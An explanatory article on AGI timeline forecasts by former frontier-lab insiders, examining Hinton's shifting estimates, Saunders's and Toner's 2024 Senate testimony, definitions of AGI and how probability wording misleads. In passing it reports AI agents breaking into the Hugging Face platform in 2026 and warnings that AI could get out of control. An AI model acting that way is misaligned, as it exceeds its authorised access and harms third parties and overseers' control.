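# AGI timeline forecasts by former employees and whistleblowers of frontier AI labs

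## Who the former insiders are and how to read a timeline claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, and forecasts of when it will arrive are called timelines. Since 2023, a number of former employees of OpenAI, Google and other leading AI companies have published timelines, and several of them give dates around 2027. Executives of the same companies also give early dates, but they have a product to sell. A former employee has seen the company's work from the inside and seems to have less to gain. An outsider may still wonder whether that person's date is based on anything beyond the public evidence.

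The companies in question train the most capable AI models, and people in the field call them frontier labs. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, a statement to a US Senate subcommittee, listed seven companies with AGI as an explicit goal: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. Five people who have left two of them come up again and again in arguments about timelines:

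- Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 at the age of 75, partly to retire.
- Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023.
- William Saunders worked for three years on the OpenAI team that looked for ways to understand and control AI systems, and resigned in February 2024.
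- Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on that team under its later name, Superalignment, until OpenAI dismissed him in 2024.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and went on to lead the scenario *AI 2027*.

How someone left a lab matters a little. Someone who resigns over safety concerns gives up a job for them, which is some evidence that the concerns are sincere. Being fired or losing a board seat isn't evidence of this, because the person didn't choose it. "Former insider" is also a loose category, since a board member and a research engineer see different things.

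A former insider is not necessarily a whistleblower, though the press often conflates the two. An opinion piece in TIME used the word "whistleblower" for the witnesses at the September 2024 Senate hearing, where Toner and Saunders both spoke. A whistleblower discloses alleged wrongdoing or danger. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, did so when he described security holes through which hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen its models. His remarks on when AGI might arrive were an opinion about the future, which an investigator could not check. The law makes roughly the same distinction. Saunders attached an open letter by current and former lab staff, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, whose signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.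 Most former insiders with timelines are not whistleblowers in the legal sense, because a forecast does not allege that anyone broke the law.

### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's charter probably has the most influential definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Saunders used it in his testimony and explained it as systems that act on their own over long periods and do most jobs people can do. The definition sets no limit on cost and doesn't specify whether the systems must outperform average workers or the best ones. Toner used an even looser definition, "AI that is roughly as smart as a human." She conceded that arguments over the definition often derail policy discussions and said that having a perfect one isn't what matters for making policy. However, the meaning of a forecast date depends heavily on which definition the forecaster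 used.

Other sources define AGI differently. METR's *AGI*, an overview by an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reserves the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including months-long projects. It also lists purely economic tests, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. Anthropic prefers the phrase "powerful AI", which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains as AI with intellectual ability at or above that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. For some years the definition also mattered commercially. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed a contract term under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The clause appears to have ended in April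 2026.

Expert surveys need definitions that can be scored, and these tend to be strict. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has run a series of polls of people who publish at the main AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines "high-level machine intelligence" as arriving when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" as arriving when machines could do the same for every occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful desk tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

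Under the loosest definitions, AGI may already exist. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an online poll of 103 researchers in which 22% said that AGI exists now. The pollsters defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample is small, but anyone giving that answer under the Forecasting Research Institute's test would also have to believe that AI already outperforms the best tenth of lawyers, accountants and engineers at their own work.

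The same expectations can produce two AGI dates under different definitions. An engineer might expect that in 2028 AI systems will beat the average worker at most paid work, at twenty times the wage. She expects them to beat the top tenth of professionals in every desk job in 2031, and the cost to drop to five times the wage in 2034. Her AGI date under OpenAI's charter is 2028 if she takes "humans" to mean average workers, but 2034 under the Forecasting Research Institute's test.

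Real answers shift by much more than that. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, and at every occupation by 2116. This is odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that could do all the tasks should be able to do the jobs, or nearly. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. They suggest that respondents may think only of physical work when they read "occupation", or that the questionnaire may have led them to give later dates by first making them think about truck drivers and surgeons. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the newest round, shows a similar gap, with 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, from answers collected in December 2024.

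So a change of wording can shift the date by more than half a century among people drawn from the same pool. An early date from a former insider might reflect something seen inside the lab or a less demanding definition of AGI, and readers can't tell which without knowing the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a good deal of disagreement remains even when both definitions and information are held constant. Language models drafted this RAND review, and human researchers directed and checked it.

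### "Plausible", "10%" and "median"

A forecaster who has settled on a definition still has to express how sure she is, and the usual wording can mislead. "Plausible in as little as three years", "a 10% chance within three years" and "a median of three years" are very different claims, but they sound similar, and a headline writer could turn any of them into "AGI in three years".

Suppose the forecaster has 100 counters, each worth one percentage point of probability, and lays them along a row of future years. She puts one on the first year, three on the second, six on the third, eight on the fourth and nine on the fifth, which is the tallest pile. The next four years get eight, six, five and four, so she has used 50 counters by the end of year nine. She spreads another 35 over the following four decades and puts the last 15 in a box for "later than that, or never".

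"A 10% chance within three years" exactly describes the near end of this row, since ten counters lie on the first three years, but the other 90 could lie anywhere later. "Plausible in as little as three years" is also true of the row, but it only requires some counters at the near end and would be just as true with three or thirty there. "A median of three years" is false of this row. The median is the point with half the counters on either side, which here is the end of year nine. To bring it down to year three, she would have to move 40 counters from later years into the first three.

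Saunders told the Senate that his timeline was "plausible". The charter's threshold for OpenAI to stop competing and help a rival, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", is a claim about the median, which is much stronger.

The distinction between a possible date and a median date affects how much an insider's forecast adds. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of beating people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Academics who had mostly never worked at a frontier lab therefore already considered 2027 possible as a group, even on this demanding definition. A former insider who calls 2027 plausible, or gives it a 10% chance, adds very little to that, while one whose median is 2027 puts the 50% point 20 years earlier than the survey did.

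The tallest pile on the row, year five, is the mode, or single most likely year. Most AGI forecasts have a long tail of late years, which puts the mode well before the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027*, the best-known example, saying that the year in the title was the mode and that their medians were somewhat later.

Some forecasts are conditional, meaning they hold only if something else happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median year of 2050, on the condition that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert put an 80% chance on that condition, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and quoting the result as "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates it. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, assuming a straight line between the panel's median and its 75% point of 2065.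 (These figures are rough because they combine medians of separate answers.) Other conditions are easier to miss. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a revision by the *AI 2027* team, makes its forecasts "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible", so they exclude slowdowns caused by a government pause or a cautious company.

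Even a carefully stated median depends on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied a median 17 years away, and the second group's implied 34. Nobody knows which format is more accurate. Former insiders usually volunteer a date in an interview or essay, which is closer to the format that yields earlier answers. That alone could make their forecasts sound much earlier than those of a panel asked for probabilities by fixed years.

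The wording also determines how much a reader can learn when the date passes. Three years without AGI does not contradict the "plausible" claim. A forecaster who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by then gave this outcome 90%, and one with a median of three years gave it 50%. The miss therefore favours the first forecaster by 0.9 to 0.5, which is less than two to one, so a single missed date is weaker evidence against a forecaster than it feels at the time. If AGI had arrived within the three years, that would have favoured the second forecaster by five to one.

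### What a former insider could add

Even when the definition and the probability are clear, a former insider might be offering any of four things, which deserve different amounts of trust.

The most obvious advantage a former insider may have is knowledge of unreleased facts, such as how a model still in training performs, what an internal test showed, or how much computing power the company has ordered. *A Right to Warn* says that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information about the capabilities and limitations of their systems". A timeline forecast based on such information could be very informative, but the letter also describes broad confidentiality agreements, so former insiders often can't share the evidence behind their dates. Knowing the facts doesn't settle the question either. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, in the same organisation and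 looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. If that's right, two people who leave the same lab at the same time could honestly give dates decades apart.

A researcher who has watched several generations of models improve may also have trained judgement about what comes next, even without secret information. Toner said that ChatGPT may have looked like a one-off leap from outside, but the people who built it saw it as one step in years of work. The argument against relying on this judgement is that knowing how to build something and knowing when it will be finished are separate skills. Grace and colleagues make this point about their own respondents, who are experts in AI research but may not be especially good at forecasting. Good judgement should show in a researcher's earlier predictions, which outsiders can check.

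A former insider can also report what colleagues believe, which is mostly what Toner did. She told the senators what staff at the companies expect, then said that she herself did not know how long there was to prepare. Such reports are useful because the big surveys don't reach these people well. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks the newest round probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, since those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names. But the colleagues an insider hears from are not a random sample. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about timing, only 10% said "a lot", although their forecasts varied very widely. People seem to overestimate how much of the field agrees with them, and there is no obvious reason why lab staff would be different.

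The remaining difference is that former insiders are willing to state their beliefs in public. At the 2024 hearing recorded in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), Senator Josh Hawley contrasted the witnesses with executives who had testified previously and who "always seem to have a very significant financial interest" in what they say. Some signatories of *A Right to Warn* said they feared retaliation. Speaking despite personal risk is decent evidence that the speaker is sincere, but not that the date is right, since a sincere person with ordinary information and judgement will produce an ordinary forecast. Still, colleagues who share the belief and stay in their jobs are mostly silent, so their views would not reach the public unless someone else was willing to speak.

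## Geoffrey Hinton's change of estimate and his departure from Google

Geoffrey Hinton shortened his timeline in a televised CBS News interview while he was still at Google. CBS recorded the interview on 1 March 2023, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2023), and published it later that month. Hinton said he had until quite recently expected "general purpose AI" to be 20 to 50 years away, but now thought it might be "20 years or less", as quoted in the University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI*. Fox News' *Lawmakers consider regulations on artificial intelligence* covered the same interview, described him as working at both Google and the university, and reported his remark that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could come to threaten humanity.

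The New York Times broke the news of Hinton's resignation on 1 May in an interview with him. He told the paper he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer" away, and no longer thought so. His departure let him talk more freely about the dangers, but it did not reveal a timeline that Google had kept quiet, because he had already given the shorter forecast and voiced his worry about extinction on CBS. Hinton denied that he had left to criticise Google. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, he wrote on Twitter that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without it reflecting on Google, which he said "has acted very responsibly". He was not a whistleblower, because he alleged no wrongdoing.

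Hinton described his earlier estimate slightly differently in the two interviews. In March he gave a range that started at 20 years, so his new upper limit was already inside it. In May he gave a range that started at 30 years and had no clear end, which makes his change of mind look much bigger. He may have had different milestones in mind or remembered his old view loosely.

### His estimates from 2023 to 2026

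On 2 May 2023, a Twitter user asked Hinton how soon AI would be smarter than a human. Hinton replied the next day, "5 to 20 years but without much confidence". He sounded surer in an MIT Technology Review interview quoted in Fortune (2023), where he said that he had "suddenly switched" his opinion about AI overtaking people and that the systems were "very close to it now".

In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in early 2024, Hinton gave a probability of 0.5 that AI would be smarter than people within 20 years and said it would probably be much smarter within a hundred, according to Analytics India Magazine. This puts his median at about 2044. The survey by Grace and colleagues, taken a few months earlier, had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The milestones aren't identical, but Hinton's median was close to that of the AI researchers surveyed.

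In April 2025 Hinton told CBS that superintelligence was 4 to 19 years away, with "a good chance it'll be here in 10 years or less". PPC Land called this a significant acceleration. That August he returned to "between five and 20 years" for AGI, in CNN's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025). In November 2026 he said on the American talk show *Firing Line* that AI could be more intelligent than humans in 3 to 10 years, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

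Converting these answers to calendar years makes them easier to compare:

| Date of statement | What he said | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 20 years or less | by 2043 |
| May 2023 | 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| Early 2024 | 50% within 20 years | median about 2044 |
| April 2025 | 4 to 19 years | 2029 to 2044 |
| August 2025 | 5 to 20 years | 2030 to 2045 |
| November 2026 | 3 to 10 years | 2029 to 2036 |

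The "acceleration" in Hinton's April 2025 forecast mostly disappears when his ranges are converted to calendar years. His range of four to 19 years was one year shorter at each end than his 2023 range, but the dates it gave were slightly later. His remark about "a good chance" within 10 years or less may be a real change if the phrase means better than even, since it would move his median from 2044 to 2035 or earlier. The far end of his range didn't move closer until 2026, when it shifted by about nine years. The near end has stayed between 2028 and 2030 since 2023.

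Hinton also uses "AGI" and "superintelligence" for much the same threshold. He told the Guardian in October 2026 that "superintelligence means smarter than people", in an interview summarised in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. Many writers reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond the best humans, so readers who apply that definition to his dates will think his forecast is more extreme than it is.

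His estimates for particular abilities can be later than his headline range. Puresource News, a minor outlet, reports that at a New York summit around the end of May 2026, less than six months before the *Firing Line* interview, he expected AI to surpass the best mathematicians within a decade and to reach Einstein's level within 20 years. If the report is accurate, he thought AI might not reach Einstein's level until 2046.

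### Why he changed his mind

Hinton's main argument is that digital systems can share what they learn in a way that brains can't. A neural network stores its knowledge in weights, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron affects the next. Suppose a company runs 10,000 identical copies of a network. Each copy reads different documents for a day and computes how its weights should change. The company averages the changes and applies the result to all the copies. After one day, each copy has benefited from 10,000 days of reading, or about 27 years.

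This works because the copies are identical, so a given weight does the same job in each. No two brains are wired alike, so the strength of a connection in one person's brain would be useless in another's. People have to share knowledge through sentences, which carry perhaps a hundred bits each, while copies of a large model can exchange trillions of bits.

One objection is that sharing spreads knowledge without creating any. If all the copies read the same internet, they learn what is on it, including its mistakes. This objection is weaker for AI agents, which carry out tasks and can learn from the results. Hinton told CBS in 2025 that agents are more dangerous than systems that only answer questions "because they can do things in the world". A second objection is that engineers were already training networks in parallel this way years before 2023, so the technique alone can't explain why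 his estimate changed when it did.

His second reason concerns backpropagation, the learning method he helped popularise in the 1980s. The network predicts something, such as the next word of a sentence, and the training program measures the error. The program then works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly. Hinton had assumed for decades that the brain uses a better method. But by 2023, the largest language models seemed to hold far more facts than any person, with at most about a trillion connections against roughly 100 trillion in a brain. If a model holds ten times as much knowledge in a hundredth of the connections, each connection holds a thousand times as much. He concluded that backpropagation might be the better learning algorithm.

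The obvious reply is that language models train on trillions of words, while a person hears at most a few hundred million by the age of 20. Brains may be good at learning a lot from little experience, and backpropagation may be good at storing a lot of experience in few connections. Neither is simply better, and the number of facts stored is a poor measure of intelligence. Hinton answered in 2023 that a trained model can learn a new task from a handful of examples, so the fair comparison is with an educated adult rather than a newborn. This seems right, but the model can learn so quickly only because it has already been trained on an enormous amount of text.

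The third reason was the models' abilities. The Chinese essayist 立平坐看云起 (2026), in *他从一个技术推动者转变为人类未来的警示者*, lists multi-step reasoning and explaining jokes among the abilities that overturned Hinton's belief that neural networks only do statistics on their data. Outsiders could have seen much of this too. Google published examples of its PaLM model explaining jokes in April 2022, and ChatGPT had been public for three months when CBS recorded its interview.

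Critics doubt that such behaviour shows understanding. After Hinton made similar claims in a 2023 television interview, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* that the programme made "essentially zero effort to press him on any of his alleged facts". Others argue that language models have no internal model of the world and cannot plan well. Hinton replies, according to Digital Watch's summary in *Are we creating alien beings?*, that AI is improving quickly on both counts, and that failures at extremely difficult tasks are a bad reason to dismiss what it can already do. This reply is only partly satisfying, because no one can tell from fast improvement where it will stop.

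The three reasons support the claim that digital intelligence could overtake biological intelligence, but even if all three are sound, they don't show when. Hinton's "5 to 20 years" also requires an estimate of how fast the systems will improve, and for this he relies on his own sense of the field.

### "Maybe a year"

By September 2026, Hinton was also making an argument about speed. On 16 September he spoke to members of Congress at a private briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders convened. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the other speakers as Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated that summer's attack by OpenAI agents on the software platform Hugging Face. The briefing was not a hearing, and nobody testified under oath. Sanders had invited both parties, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came, according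 to the Korean report *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (SBS News, 2026).

Afterwards Hinton told reporters that AI had reached the point of "designing better AI" and would get out of control unless people slowed it down. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, he answered "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year". NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports the exchange, relying on an NBC News report. In a separate remark about other people's forecasts, he said that estimates for superintelligence had come down from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and that "a lot of the researchers" now say only a few years.

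Some outlets ran the two remarks together. The Turkish report *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, from Cumhuriyet, puts "maybe a year" directly after the sentence about researchers who expect superintelligence in a few years, so Hinton appears to predict superintelligence for 2027. *Нобелов лауреат предупреди*, from the Bulgarian outlet Taralej, joins the remarks in the same way.

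A deadline for action can come years before the event it is meant to prevent. If AI will surpass people in 2030, and a law takes three years to pass and enforce, then Congress has to start in 2027. "Maybe a year" is therefore compatible with every range Hinton has given since 2023. It is also very hard to check. If September 2027 passes with no new law and no disaster, he could still be right that Congress has missed its chance. He was already a little less strict three weeks later. In an interview of 6 October, reported in Huxiu's *AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), he said that there might be one or two years left to prepare regulation and safety tests. (He had also signed a joint paper on AI in September.)

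### How much his judgement adds

Hinton's case is unusual among those of former insiders because it depends so little on inside knowledge. He cites no secret results, and anyone who knows how neural networks are trained can follow his argument about copies and weights. His endorsement of that argument is some evidence for it, since he would probably know of a standard refutation if there were one. But a reader who has checked the steps and found them sound has little reason to become much more confident because Hinton agrees.

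Hinton's authority matters more for his dates, because readers have no reasoning to check there. His judgement deserves some weight. He worked on neural networks for decades when most of the field thought they were a dead end, and his change of mind is hard to explain as self-interest because it made his life's work look more dangerous. However, his 2016 forecast about radiologists counts against him.

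Hinton claims very little precision for his estimate. In a conversation with Sanders reported by Fortune, he compared predicting AI to driving in fog, saying that the next year or two are clear but "10 years out, we have no idea". Most of his range of 3 to 10 years falls in the period he says he can't see well. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, responded to his first warnings by arguing that readers should weigh how confident he is as well as how frightened. His original post included the words "without much confidence", which people often leave out when they repeat the range.

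In October 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's estimate of a 10% or greater risk of catastrophe. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Hinton responded that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed, and that Nvidia profits from rapid AI development. The first point is a fair answer to Huang's confidence that there is practically no danger, but it applies equally to Hinton's figures. Hinton more or less accepts this; he told the Guardian that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk". He was talking about the chance of extinction, but if he means his dates the same way, they are closer to warnings than to calibrated forecasts.

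Hinton's most recent change of mind was also partly due to another former insider, Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center. Christiano spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 (covered in Field's *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). Until then Hinton had thought the danger was about a decade away, according to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, which cites the Daily Mail. According to Albeu's *Geoffrey Hinton paralajmëron*, an Albanian report, Hinton said that he now hears from Christiano that it could happen within 18 months, and that this frightens him. Because the 18-month figure is Christiano's, if Hinton shortens his own timeline in response, outsiders who treat the two men's forecasts as independent will count some of the same evidence twice.

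## Sworn testimony: the September 2024 Senate hearing

On 17 September 2024, four former insiders testified under oath and answered senators' questions in public. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists them as witnesses before its subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired. Hinton was not among them, and his briefing to members of Congress in September 2026 was private and not under oath.

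William Saunders, a former safety researcher, and Helen Toner, a former board member, were the two of the four witnesses who came from OpenAI. David Evan Harris worked at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023, on teams for election interference and responsible AI. Margaret Mitchell was a researcher at Microsoft and Google. At Google she helped invent model cards, documents that set out what an AI model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. The subcommittee subtitled the hearing "Insiders' Perspectives", but only Saunders gave a forecast of his own.

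### Saunders's two forecasts

Saunders said in his prepared statement that AGI was "plausible" in "as little as three years", using the definition in OpenAI's charter. At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses when AI would be as smart as people, and told them they didn't have to answer. According to the transcript published by Hendrix, Saunders replied that he had put at least a 10% chance on "something that could be catastrophically dangerous within about three years". He said many people inside OpenAI talked about similar things, and that it would probably take longer.

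These are forecasts of different events. AGI under the charter has to do most jobs that people can do, while a catastrophically dangerous system might do far less. Earlier in the hearing, Saunders had spoken of models that could help novices make biological weapons or carry out unprecedented cyberattacks, and a model could do either without being able to run a shop or teach a class. He also said "could be", so he was forecasting that a dangerous system would exist, not that it would cause a disaster.

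The probabilities differ too. "At least 10%" sets a minimum, which "plausible" doesn't, and "probably longer" means he put the chance within three years below 50%, so his median was later than 2027. He mentioned five and ten years as alternatives but didn't say how likely either was.

Saunders may have meant AGI both times, since Blumenthal's question was about human-level AI. If so, the 10% in his closing answer was his probability for what he had called "plausible", and it is unremarkable compared with the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The 10% was a minimum, so he may have thought the chance was quite a bit higher, but nobody asked him.

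It is also unclear when his three years began. He said "when I thought about this", and gave the estimate as part of his reason for leaving OpenAI. If he formed it before he resigned in February 2024, the three years end around the beginning of 2027, not in September 2027. Blumenthal didn't follow up and called on Harris next. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* reported the prepared line, which was easier to repeat.

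### The olympiad result

Saunders's main evidence for fast progress was o1, a model OpenAI had announced five days before the hearing. In high school, he had spent years training for an international programming contest. He said the new system "leaps from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal" and did better than he had.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows that the gold-medal score depended on a relaxed submission limit. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, contestants have ten hours to solve six programming problems and may submit up to 50 programs per problem for automatic scoring. Under these rules, a version of o1 that OpenAI had trained further in programming scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile and just short of a bronze medal. It passed the gold threshold, with about 362 points, only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem.

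The system wrote a large number of candidate programs for each problem and then had to choose 50 to submit, using the contest's public test cases, further tests that the model had written, and a scoring function trained to recognise good programs. Submitting 50 at random would have scored only 156 points on average. With 10,000 submissions, the system didn't need to choose well, because the official grader identified the good programs. So it could write gold-level programs but couldn't reliably identify them. Most jobs have no such grader, so producing a good draft among thousands isn't enough without a way to pick it out.

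Saunders therefore left out a condition that changes the meaning of the result. But his broader point about speed was sound, and OpenAI's report contains better evidence for it. In simulated Codeforces contests with only ten submissions allowed, the older model GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors, while the specially trained version of o1 beat 93% of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* reports that in 2025, the year after the hearing, an OpenAI system reached gold level under the human time limit and the 50-submission cap, using general-purpose models with no special training for the contest.

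Saunders didn't need inside knowledge for any of this. He had left OpenAI seven months before it announced o1, and anyone could read the results on the company's website. A contest score also isn't enough by itself to predict when AGI will arrive. Saunders conceded that there were "significant gaps to close" before AGI, but he didn't say what they were or how fast they were closing, questions on which inside knowledge might have been valuable.

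### What Toner reported

Toner told the senators that many people inside the leading companies thought they might reach AGI in 10 or 20 years, and that some believed it could be one to three years away. She drew on her time on OpenAI's board and on years of contact with AI researchers and executives.

Toner's testimony is useful evidence of what the staff believed. It suggests that AGI was more than a marketing slogan to them, and companies whose staff expect AGI within a decade or two may take risks that would otherwise make little sense. But it doesn't show that the staff were right. Toner gave no counts, so the group expecting AGI within three years might have been one employee in twenty or one in three. The forecasts also varied by a factor of about ten, which suggests that inside knowledge wasn't enough to determine when AGI would arrive.

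Toner didn't endorse the short timelines. When Senator Josh Hawley asked her whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said it depended "entirely on how rapidly their research progresses". She said she would have serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were correct, but added that they "may well be wrong".

Blumenthal had already shortened the timeline in his opening remarks, before any witness spoke. He mentioned 10 or 20 years and then said that "one to three years has been the latest prediction", presumably drawing on the written statements. Toner described two groups who held different views at the same time, but "latest" suggested that experts had moved from the longer estimate to the shorter one. Although Blumenthal was sympathetic and well briefed, he left out that only some insiders held the short view.

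### Whether the date matters

In answer to Blumenthal's closing question, Harris said that the date "might not be that important for you". He had attended conferences organised by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, with hundreds of researchers who were trying to prevent AI from wiping out humanity. Harris worked on bias, faked videos and harm to children, but he found that these researchers wanted almost the same laws as he did. These included licensing and registration of AI systems, liability for the companies, and labels on AI-generated content.

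His argument works for laws that are worth having whether AGI arrives in three years or thirty, but it is much weaker for measures that would be hard to justify unless AGI were close, such as stopping the training of new models. Toner's answer to Hawley also counts against his argument, since she thought the adequacy of OpenAI's precautions depended on the speed of its research.

Blumenthal agreed with Harris and said that if someone told him not to worry for five or ten years, he "wouldn't believe that person anyway". This is a reasonable attitude to a severe risk, but if he would act the same way after hearing a late forecast, he doesn't need an early one to make up his mind.

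Mitchell raised a more basic objection, saying that she didn't know what it means for an AI system to have human-level intelligence. She could make sense of a system that does well on many tasks that matter to people, but she thought it was a mistake to lump those tasks together and call the result human-like. She would rather have developers build systems for particular tasks, because those can be tested more rigorously and are easier to control.

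If Mitchell is right, the question of when AI will be "as smart as people" may have no good answer. OpenAI's charter partly avoids the problem by referring to work instead of intelligence, since people can in principle check which jobs machines do better. Saunders was asked about AI as smart as people but answered about catastrophically dangerous AI, which may be more useful for a senator to know about.

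### What the oath adds

Under US law, a witness commits perjury by wilfully stating something material that he doesn't believe to be true. This gives weight to claims about past events, such as Saunders's account of OpenAI's security holes, because he could have been prosecuted for making it up.

A forecast differs from factual testimony because a witness can lie about it only by claiming a belief he doesn't hold. The oath is some evidence that Saunders put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 10% or more, but his resignation was already good evidence of that. The oath doesn't show that his estimate was well founded, and nothing that happens by 2027 could prove "at least 10%" false. The olympiad claim shows that the oath didn't ensure his factual testimony was complete, though there is no sign that Saunders meant to mislead anyone.

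The witnesses also did not feel free to tell the senators everything they knew. Toner said she would answer Hawley as far as she could "without breaching any confidentiality obligations", and Saunders described exit agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising OpenAI.

The senators' questions probably added more to the testimony than the oath did. Saunders gave a probability only because Blumenthal asked about timing, and one or two more questions could have established what he meant by "catastrophically dangerous" and where the 10% came from. Instead, much of the hearing was about what should go into a framework for regulating AI that Blumenthal and Hawley had already drafted. *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account from Princeton CITP, covers the recommendations in detail but gives no date for AGI.

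### The three-year window

Counting from the hearing, Saunders's three years end in September 2027. By December 2026, 27 of the 36 months had passed.

In 2024 Toner told Senator Marsha Blackburn that AI agents were "pretty basic" and that companies hoped at first to build assistants that could book a flight or schedule a meeting. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Chris Painter, the president of METR, told another Senate subcommittee that agents could complete tasks that would take human experts days. This is a big change in two years, but agents could complete some tasks of that length without outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

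Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI forecaster, told the same hearing that AI now writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the companies were starting to train AI to do the whole research process. In Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he puts the chance that they succeed by the end of 2028 at about 50%. AGI would have to do many other kinds of work besides AI research. Kokotajlo is known for early forecasts, yet the date by which he gives this narrower milestone even odds is 15 months after Saunders's window closes. AGI by September 2027 is still possible, but it looks unlikely.

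Saunders's closing answer is harder to score because he forecast something that *could* be catastrophically dangerous and set no threshold for that. He had named autonomous cyberattacks as one way AGI could cause catastrophic harm. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where Mitchell was working when she testified. The break-in was not a catastrophe, but one reader could argue that such systems now exist and another could insist on a system able to shut down a country's power grid, without either being clearly wrong.

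### Testimony in autumn 2026

Kokotajlo's forecast is much easier to use than either of Saunders's. He gave a date and a probability for a specific event, the automation of AI research, and separated his own guess from his team's looser view that it "could happen any year now". He expects that automation to make everything move "faster and faster", so quoting his date as one for AGI would be a mistake.

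Kokotajlo has unusually relevant experience, since forecasting AI was part of his job at OpenAI. But he left in 2024, and his description of the companies in 2026 relies on other people's accounts. For example, he quoted a published statement by Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, that he barely looks at raw code any more. The forecast also depends on what governments do. Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend around half of their computing power on AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to, for example, 10%. If Congress required that cut and 2028 passed without automated research, the missed forecast would be weak evidence about his judgement.

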